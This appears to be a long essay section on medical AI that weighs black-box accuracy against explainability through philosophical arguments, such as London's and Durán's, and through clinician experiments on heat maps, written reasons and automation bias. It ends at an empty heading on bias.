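In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is kept when an image model's numbers are translated into named features. In the best case, the features accounted for 94% of the variation in the original numbers. With only ten features, a list 99.4% shorter, they recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance on later tasks. A doctor can read ten named features, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a short, readable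 formula on top of an image model.

Rudin's objection still applies to the lost 6%, because the rebuilt numbers are only an approximation and the missing part could matter for a particular patient. The features' names are also uncertain. A feature called "fluid at the base of the lung" may also respond to something else that often appears in the same X-rays, a problem that concept bottleneck models have with their labels. Researchers can test a name by switching the feature off and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. Testing every feature that affects a diagnosis would take a lot of work, and the results so far concern how medical models represent images. They do not yet explain why a particular patient received a particular diagnosis.

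## Whether proven accuracy makes an explanation unnecessary

A hospital may have good evidence that a black-box model's answers are usually right, even if it can't see how the model works or rely on an explanation of it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that such evidence is enough. Blackman and Veerapen found neither a consensus on this question nor a trend towards one in the publications they reviewed. They treat London as the leading figure on one side. The other side follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wants to make explicability a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

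### London's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Medicine uses many treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.
2. What justifies their use is evidence from tests that patients benefit, with or without a theory of how the treatments work.
3. A black box that has passed comparable tests has the same justification.
4. Choosing a less accurate model because people can explain it leads to missed diseases and needless procedures.

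London concludes that where doctors know little about underlying causes, a general rule that medical AI must be explainable will harm patients.

Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. London's examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which steadies patients' moods for reasons researchers still can't explain. Blackman and Veerapen quote other writers who add paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of black boxes, but presents London's examples as the best objection to that view.

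London also points out that a convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually proved them wrong.

London argues that hospitals should use a model only for the task on which researchers have tested it. The tests should include data from varied settings and trials that compare the model with usual care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. The pneumonia model with the asthma rule would not have met this standard, because nobody had tested it for deciding whom to send home. The last premise also applies only where the black box is more accurate, which is common for images but much less common for tables of patient data.

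### When a reliable process is enough

Process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, supports the same conclusion. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, even if the believer can't say how the process works. For example, people trust their eyesight in good light without knowing any optics. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applied the idea to computer simulations under the name "computational reliabilism", and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extended it to machine learning.

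Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, brought it to medicine. They imagine a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. Doctors can justifiably believe that a dose is right if the program is reliable, and four kinds of evidence bear on that:

- Verification compares the program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data.
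- Robustness analysis checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how someone built it.
- The program's record shows where it has succeeded and failed.
- Experts judge whether its results make sense.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem. If a second program explains the black box, the doctor needs a reason to trust that program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to LIME or a heat map, but not to a white-box model, because a doctor who adds up a CURB-65 score needs no second program. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is also unclear, since they first write that reliability does not require transparency and later that it does.

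Durán and Jongsma accept that reliabilism addresses what a doctor should believe and does not settle what the doctor should do. For example, a reliable model might predict that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups could say they were putting safety first, and they would still have to choose between these options even if the model were more accurate.

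### Whether a bad explanation is worse than none

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) reached a conclusion close to London's, based on the faults of post-hoc explanations. They argue that such explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. An explanation may also hinder the investigation of a mistake, because it only approximates the function that produced the output. A law that required explanations could keep some of the most accurate models off the market, because very complex models are the hardest to approximate.

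Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how well a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. Many doctors have never read the trials behind a drug they prescribe. They trust the drug because a regulator approved it and other experts examine and use it, and Babic and colleagues think medical AI could earn trust in the same way.

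However, most AI devices on the US market at the time had reached it by a route that requires a company to show only that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A black box that has not been tested on patients lacks the justification of a drug that has passed its trials, so London's argument covers fewer products than it may seem to.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without matching the AI's calculation. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Similarly, a doctor who has seen many approximate explanations may learn to predict how the AI's output will change when a patient's data change. This is possible, but it depends on how doctors respond to such explanations, and the experiments cited in the paper had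 mixed results.

### How far a model resembles a drug

The comparison with drugs is the weakest part of London's argument, because a model's performance depends heavily on where and when people use it. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic's example of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. It outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Drug trial results don't transfer perfectly either, since a drug tested on younger adults may act differently in frail older ones, but we don't expect a drug's effect to depend on a hospital's lighting.

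A model's accuracy can also decline over time. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, whereas many black-box algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an unchanged model can become unreliable if conditions around it change. In their example, a toxic factory causes severe cancers in one zip code, and a black box correctly learns to diagnose serious disease there when a scan is ambiguous. The factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, but the model keeps making the same diagnosis and some patients have unnecessary surgery. The error is hard to notice because a patient whose harmless tumour was removed looks like a patient who was cured. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal it.

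Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the quality of the algorithm and its training data. A hospital can look for these failures if the developer is open about both, and a wrong answer can still come with a sensible-looking explanation. This is a good reply in the Thai case, where explaining the model's reasoning would not have fixed the poor lighting. It is less convincing in the factory case, because if the model were a readable formula with a weight for zip code, anyone who knew that the factory had closed could question that weight without waiting for a trial.

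Doctors also know more about unexplained drugs than the comparison suggests. No one can say why lithium steadies mood, but doctors know that the kidneys remove it from the body and that too much is poisonous, so they check kidney function and measure the drug in the blood. They can use theory to anticipate some failures before a trial reveals them. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who argues that a doctor prescribing lithium knows which facts went into the decision and can hold back if the trials included few people like the patient. They respond that a doctor can compare a patient with a black box's training data in the same way. This works for age or ethnicity but is harder for an image, where the difference that matters might be the make of the scanner or something nobody recorded.

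Cinà and colleagues also find the analogy misguided because hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, since users need to understand such a machine well enough to control the ways it can fail. They add that not knowing how a drug works is a gap that should be closed and shouldn't serve as a model for other technology. Durán and Jongsma use imaging to argue the opposite, observing that doctors take responsibility for MRI scans without fully understanding the scanner. Both observations are correct. Operators need to know when the machine goes wrong, and thorough testing of a black box can provide some of that knowledge.

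Cinà and colleagues also reject the choice between testing and explaining. They argue that every model needs thorough evaluation, and that whether it also needs an explanation depends on its use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need one, but a model that predicts complications may if doctors are supposed to judge the reasons for each risk. They also point out that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary practice, and can soon be out of date. When explainability would reduce accuracy, they recommend deciding case by case. This is compatible with London's conclusion, which opposes only a general rule.

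### Whether critics hold machines to a higher standard

Lipton observed that doctors' own reasons are post-hoc explanations. If so, demanding explanations from software may be a double standard. Durán and Jongsma use this objection to defend black boxes, as do Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026).

If people manage without faithful explanations from doctors, perhaps they can manage without any from machines. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They defend post-hoc explanations because patients and colleagues find doctors' reasons worth having even though they are imperfect.

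There are also grounds for treating doctors and AI differently. One doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, whereas, as Cinà and colleagues stress, software can spread quickly to a large part of the population, with the same fault in every copy. For many tasks, hospitals can also choose a model whose reasoning people can inspect directly, which isn't possible with a doctor. It is reasonable to hold AI to a stricter standard where meeting it requires little sacrifice.

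### Accuracy in doctors' hands

Hatherley had earlier made a stronger case for interpretability with Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard. Blackman and Veerapen quote its central claim, that the argument for accuracy rests on the false assumption that more accurate models necessarily make patients healthier. The benefit of a model that gives advice depends on whether doctors use it, believe it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

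A less accurate model could do more good if doctors acted on its flags more often. Suppose doctors working alone would miss 300 of 1,000 patients with a disease. A black box flags 240 of those 300, and a readable model flags 200. If doctors act on half of the black box's flags and three-quarters of the readable model's, the black box leads to 120 extra diagnoses and the readable model to 150. With these figures, the readable model does better whenever doctors follow it more than 1.2 times as often as the black box.

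Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard give several reasons to expect such a difference. People often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake. Experts are especially prone to this, and opacity appears to make it worse. Some doctors also want a tool mainly to point out part of an image for them to interpret themselves, so knowing why it chose that part may help them more than a few extra points of accuracy. Even if the preference for readable models were only a prejudice, developers would have reason to respect it, because a model has no benefit if doctors refuse to use it.

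This is a serious objection to London's last premise as usually stated, because a more accurate model is not necessarily better for patients. It is less damaging to his wider position, because he asks for trials that measure patients' outcomes. Babic and colleagues also want to know how devices perform when their users operate them. A trial that gave some doctors the black box and others the readable model would settle which did more good, and all sides would have to accept the result. Until someone runs that trial, neither the black box's higher AUC nor the readable model's clearer formula is enough to decide which to buy.

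### Values inside a recommendation

Some objections would remain even if doctors followed a black box perfectly. Véliz and colleagues imagine a doctor consulting a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy for a patient. The recommendation may rest on a judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, but neither doctor nor patient can find out whether it does. If the patient would rather avoid suffering than live as long as possible, the advice may override that wish without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues argue that this can undermine informed consent.

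Durán and Jongsma argue that a medical AI system takes the decision away from patients when it offers only one treatment, whether or not the system is opaque. They would have it rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, and let the patient decide. For example, one hypothetical treatment might give a 60% chance of surviving five years but cause months of severe nausea, while another gives a 50% chance with few side effects. Displaying only the first would make the choice for the patient, but a black-box system can display both with their figures. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, likewise argues that doctors and patients can share decisions without an interpretable model.

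That solution works when the model predicts outcomes, but less well when it has learned to recommend treatments by copying doctors' past decisions. If those doctors rarely offered chemotherapy to people over 80, the network may have learned their opinion of what older patients want along with sound medical reasons. Adding a second row to the screen would not separate the two. In *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) doubts that leaving doctors the final say will protect patients, because a belief that "the computer knows best" may mean that the software decides in practice, though he presents this as a warning, not an empirical finding.

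### Reading a screening mammogram

A screening mammogram is close to the best case for London's argument. The model answers the same narrow question for every woman, which is whether the image shows signs of cancer that call for more tests. Biopsies and later follow-up help check the answer. Because the input is an image, a black box is likely to be noticeably more accurate than a readable model. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer, and radiologists find 50 of the cancers with a black box and 44 with a readable model, with equal numbers of false alarms. Requiring the readable model would leave six more women with an undetected cancer. Babic and colleagues take the same view of a neural network that detects abnormal heart rhythms, where they think accuracy matters a lot and understanding matters less.

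The radiologist needs to know which part of the breast looks suspicious to examine it and plan a biopsy. But the location is part of the network's output, and experts can check its accuracy as they would any other output. Providing the location doesn't require an explanation of how the network found it.

The values involved are also fairly easy to make public. A screening programme has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found, but it can set and publish that threshold without examining the model's inner workings. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure has argued that unexplainable AI can't meet the standard of public reason, the idea that public institutions owe citizens justifications they can accept despite their different beliefs. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* replies that a regulator can give public reasons for permitting a tool,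 such as its results in trials, without explaining how the tool works.

Accuracy on past images would still not be enough. Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so a model could match the biopsy results better and still lead to more needless surgery, the error Véliz and colleagues describe. The evidence has to come from trials that follow the women's health, and each clinic has to keep checking the results, particularly after it buys a new scanner. If a black box passes those tests and a readable model does worse, the clinic should use the black box, because its benefit can be measured and the women being screened largely agree on what they want from the test.

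### Withdrawing treatment as futile

Doctors call a treatment futile when they judge that it is very unlikely to work or not worth pursuing. In intensive care, the patient usually dies when treatment is withdrawn. A hospital might use a model to predict a patient's chance of recovery and stop treatment if the chance is too low. London's argument depends on proof that the model is accurate, which is hard to get in this case.

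Measured accuracy can be misleading when a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose that 100 patients with a certain brain injury would each have a 10% chance of recovering if treatment continued, but a model gives them 1%. The hospital stops treatment when the predicted chance is below 2%, and all 100 die. In the records the model looks almost perfect, although about ten of the patients would have recovered with treatment. Training a new version on those records would push the predicted chance even lower. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, and learning from patients whose treatment continued despite a poor forecast. This would help, though those patients may have been unusual, for instance because a doctor had seen some sign of hope.

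A readable model trained on the same records would contain the same error, as the pneumonia model did. But a doctor could see which facts lowered the patient's predicted chance of survival, and could ask whether earlier patients with those facts in their records had died of their illness or because someone had stopped their treatment.

Even a perfect forecast would not settle the main disagreement. Prince and colleagues note that any cut-off, whether a 1% or a 0.01% chance of full recovery, is arbitrary, and that a patient may reasonably want a treatment with very little chance of success when the alternative is certain death. Sometimes the dispute is about whether survival would be worth having, for example without any awareness. Doctors also sometimes tell a family that nothing more can be done when the real reason for stopping is that the treatment is too expensive. Research repeatedly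 finds that poor transparency about the prognosis and the reason for stopping contributes to these disputes. A black box that returned only the word "futile" could combine all these judgements and leave the family unable to tell which one to contest.

Prince and colleagues accept that a black box's greater accuracy might outweigh its lack of transparency, because doctors' own forecasts near the end of life are often inaccurate and better ones could help patients choose according to their values. However, they treat accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and insist that doctors or courts keep the final responsibility. They also point to an explainable model that accurately predicted deaths among patients on ventilators up to a year ahead, so a hospital may not have to choose between accuracy and transparency.

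The same limits apply to software that would predict what an unconscious patient wants. Relatives get this wrong in a third to a half of cases, and researchers have proposed a model trained on the patient's own data that might do better. But Prince and colleagues observe that people may prefer that their families decide, even knowing that their families are less accurate. Respecting that preference could rule out using the software, or at least relying on it alone.

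Babic and colleagues describe a comparable case, a model that decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use a readable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy as "the price we pay for procedural fairness". The reasons for using a readable model are at least as strong for futility, where the decision is irreversible, the people affected disagree about what counts as a good outcome, and the records can't show who would have lived if treatment had continued. A black-box forecast could still inform the conversation if researchers had tested it on patients whose treatment continued, but a hospital should not use it as the basis for overruling a family.

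## Whether clinicians catch more errors when they see the reasons

A doctor who has the final say over a model's advice has to work out when that advice is wrong. Many people expect that clinicians who can see why a model gave an answer will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

Clinicians can over-rely on advice, following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. To measure both mistakes, a study needs some cases in which the model is wrong and a comparison group that sees the same advice without explanations. Many studies lack one or the other. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant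 could have scored well by accepting all of it.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. In a hypothetical yes-or-no diagnosis of 1,000 patients, explanations could make doctors more willing to follow the model whether or not it is right.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Correct decisions if the model is right for 800 | Correct decisions if the model is right for 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
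| Without explanations | 85% | 70% | 680 + 140 = 820 | 510 + 280 = 790 |
| With explanations | 95% | 50% | 760 + 100 = 860 | 570 + 200 = 770 |

With the better model, explanations raise the doctors' accuracy by four percentage points, even though the doctors catch only 50% of its errors instead of 70%. The same change in behaviour lowers their accuracy with the worse model. A rise in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that explanations help doctors catch errors.

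### Heat maps and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested models designed to make errors. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

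Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives these figures:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the standard model. The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps are unlikely to undo all the damage but might undo half of it.

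The biased models relied on shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data without being medically relevant. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. The explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as bones with low density. These heat maps showed what the network used, whereas most critics of heat maps worry that they may hide it. But most clinicians evidently did not catch the error, which required them to notice the colour on the bones, realise that low bone density gives away a patient's age, and conclude that the model was diagnosing pneumonia by age.

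### Reasons for choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested explanations in words instead of heat maps. They asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each of 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). The clinicians made five choices unaided and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong.

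Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction, much as a SHAP display would. Others gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone who cannot sleep. A placebo explanation said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, which let the researchers separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one.

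| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357. None of the explanations made a detectable difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, only the four-fact explanation lowered scores significantly below the unaided level. This doesn't establish that the four-fact explanation is worse than none, because the gap between the score with it (0.262) and the score with no explanation (0.298) is within the margin of error. The experiment does show that seeing plausible facts about the patient did not protect clinicians against bad advice.

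Relying too little on the model was the larger problem. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with the model's help, almost exactly what they had scored alone. This was partly understandable, because each recommendation was attributed to a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn from experience how far to trust it, and because experts often disagree about antidepressants.

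### A formula in plain view

These experiments tested explanations added to a prediction. A white-box model might help clinicians more, because it shows them the calculation itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compared models that made identical predictions. Some of the 3,800 participants saw the model's whole calculation, and others saw a black box. The models also used different numbers of facts.

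People who saw a clear model that used few facts were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. Someone busy working through the arithmetic may not check whether the answer is absurd.

The participants were lay people estimating apartment prices. A doctor who uses CURB-65 every week knows the score's weaknesses and might do better. The result still counts against the argument for white-box models, because the participants had everything they needed to check the prediction and caught fewer errors.

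Poursabzi-Sangdeh's result is consistent with the asthma case, in which researchers found a dangerous rule by reading a model. Those researchers were looking for faults in the whole model, with no patient waiting, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants were trying to get one answer right at a time. A hospital that buys a readable model should probably have a few people examine it thoroughly before use, rather than expect every doctor to find its faults while treating patients.

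### Experiments in which explanations helped

Chanda and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that explains its melanoma diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. Compared with the same kind of AI without explanations, it significantly increased doctors' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but their accuracy rose only slightly and not significantly. A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found a significant gain in accuracy over AI without explanations. The overall figure can't show whether the dermatologists overruled more of the AI's wrong answers or followed more of its right ones.

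*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes relying too little on AI from relying too much. In the trial, 125 readers from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 head CT scans. Each reader saw every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the readers were radiologists and 75 were novices, and that the AI was wrong in 20% of cases.

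Readers lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice, partly because an AI that is right four times out of five gives a reader four chances to reject good advice for every chance to accept bad advice. Annotations reduced this under-reliance, especially on difficult scans that did show bleeding. When the annotated advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI, which would raise a reader's accuracy from 75% to about 85%. That comparison measures the combined effect of the prediction and the annotation. The annotations helped mainly by leading readers to accept more good advice, whereas people usually expect explanations to help them catch errors.

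### Written reasons from GPT-4

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues give a fuller breakdown in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases each from scans and a short description. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The ranges in the table show how the radiologists' behaviour varied depending on whether GPT-4's explanation itself was correct.

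| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed | Radiologists' gain over control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. The figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five, which radiologists followed far too readily. A list may look complete, so that a doctor stops thinking of other options. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have done better than the single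 diagnosis because the answers were better and radiologists were more willing to accept right ones.

The researchers tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's better answers in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still outperformed the single diagnosis after they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage when they kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The second check may be too strict, because it discards the cases where the formats differed most.

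Radiologists in the step-by-step group accepted GPT-4's correct diagnoses about as often when the explanation was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%). If they had been using the explanations to decide whether to believe a diagnosis, we would expect them to have accepted fewer of the diagnoses with faulty explanations. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis and skimmed the explanation.

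### Reasons that are quick to check

An explanation may help only when checking it takes less effort than solving the case, which would account for much of the conflict between these studies. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues that supports this idea. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, or when participants earned money for correct answers. When an explanation was as complicated as the task, people went back to accepting the machine's answer.

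An annotation on a head CT scan is easy to check because it marks one spot, and the reader can look there for blood. Like the location of a suspicious area on a mammogram, it is closer to part of the answer than to a reason for it. If the AI misses a bleed, however, it has nothing to annotate. The heat maps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues were harder to check because they required a chain of inference. The four facts in the antidepressant study were easy to confirm but didn't establish that the drug was a good choice.

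*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. In one, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer cases. The added detail made the explanations harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy, but did not change trust. In another, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and saliency maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding the maps was not significant, so nearly all the benefit came from the AI's prediction.

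### Expertise

People who know less about a task usually gain more from advice but are less able to tell when it is wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment on skin disease that Xuhai Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They compared a prediction alone with three kinds of explanation: similar images, heat maps and text from a language model. Lay people judging whether moles were cancerous became more accurate with every kind of explanation, largely because they deferred to the AI. The language model's text raised their confidence even when the AI was wrong, and they often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones.

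In Xu's study, clinicians resisted wrong advice better and performed best when they saw only the prediction. The melanoma follow-up found the opposite. The tasks may account for the difference. Chanda and colleagues gave dermatologists explanations designed around the features they already look for in a melanoma, whereas Xu's clinicians had to list possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions and were given more general explanations.

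Other studies also found larger benefits for non-specialists. In an earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), non-specialists benefited from explained advice when it was correct. Annotations improved accuracy and doctors' opinion of the advice, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. When the advice came from a language model, novices reading brain MRI scans gained most and expert neuroradiologists gained little, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* (2026). The model's suggestions were more accurate for the experts, who needed them least, because the experts described the scans better.

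AI advice can help readers find more abnormalities but also lead them to raise more false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT* (2026), emergency clinicians with AI found critical abnormalities on head scans about as often as radiologists without it. Across all readers, AI raised sensitivity from 82.8% to 89.7%, but the share of normal scans they correctly cleared fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a critical abnormality, readers with AI would find about 7 more of them and raise about 50 more false alarms. Some of the false alarms may come from automation bias, though readers may also have chosen to be more cautious after the AI raised a doubt.

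Clinicians also differ in how they respond to explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, but their responses to its explanations varied. Years of practice don't seem to predict this well. Among the dermatologists in the melanoma follow-up, experience was unrelated to the benefit of explanations.

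### Time, order and how often the model errs

Checking a reason takes time. In the head CT trial, correct annotated advice saved less than two seconds per scan compared with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers apparently used the time they saved to look at the annotations. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room may skip this check and would then rely on whatever trust the annotation inspires.

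Most experiments provide little evidence on this because they take place on a screen, away from patients. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers and students looked at X-rays on their own devices and could not go back to an earlier image, which may be one reason their accuracy was lower than expected. Ud Din and colleagues describe a rare exception, a study that put an accurate model with heat maps into the daily work of 45 emergency physicians. The physicians did not change their diagnoses, so their patients did not benefit. The physicians may have been too busy to use the advice or may have trusted their own judgement more.

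Xu and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, which suggests asking doctors to commit to an initial diagnosis first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones made little difference. Both findings could be true, because people who see advice early use it more, which helps if the advice is usually right and hurts if it is often wrong.

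An experiment's results therefore depend heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Half of the AI predictions in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues came from a biased model, and a third of the antidepressant recommendations were wrong. In the head CT trial, one AI answer in five was wrong, and the results were more favourable. A good screening product may be wrong much less often. Clinicians would then lose little by following it, but they would also get little practice at noticing errors, and might be less alert to the rare case where their own judgement matters.

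### Trust, satisfaction and correct decisions

Studies often measure whether clinicians trust or like an explanation and then treat a good rating as evidence that it works. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the measure. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly and improved decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two had good results, two had bad results, one found no effect and one was mixed. In one of the studies with bad results, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified.

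Even the 23 successes probably overstate the benefit. The review counts the study of 35 neurosurgeons among them, although the prediction alone gained five points and the saliency maps added less than one more. The studies also tend to be small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias.

Clinicians can be wrong about whether they have understood an explanation. One of the eight better studies tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output and found that they often overestimated their understanding. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who said they knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful and felt more confident, but they made worse choices. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it. Spitzer's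 radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, although one format led many of them to accept wrong diagnoses.

More trust in a model is an improvement only when the model is right. A hospital choosing between two displays should give its own clinicians a set of past cases, including some that the model got wrong, and count how often they accept wrong answers and reject right ones. A satisfaction survey can't replace this. The two designs that passed the safety test in the review were built to make it harder for clinicians to agree with the model. One added deliberate friction, and the other, which its developers called "judicial", presented contrasting explanations for the clinician to decide between. Clinicians may like such displays less than a single confident answer.

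### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians' wishes still matter, because clinicians can ignore a tool that doesn't answer their questions. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians mostly wanted to know whether an output applied to the patient in front of them, how it fitted into their work and what action it called for. Their needs also varied with their role. After a fall-risk alert, for example, a nurse might want to know whether to switch on a bed alarm, and a doctor whether to change a sedative.

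Sixteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that developers may be explaining the wrong thing. Knowing that lactate contributed 30 points to a sepsis score doesn't tell a doctor whether to start antibiotics. The clinicians also learned about their systems by trying them out and seeing how they behaved, which is close to how Hatherley and colleagues think imperfect explanations become useful. They relied largely on their institutions to judge whether a system was trustworthy at all. That seems sensible, since a single doctor sees too few cases to measure a model's error rate, but it works only if someone in the institution has measured it.

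Patients and physicians may want different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a November 2026 study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than physicians with counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the AI's answer.

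These preferences are hard to satisfy without misleading people. A model that has learned only associations can't identify causes, so any causal explanation of its output has to come from outside medical knowledge. Patients who like counterfactuals may also mistake them for treatment advice.

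## Finding and correcting bias

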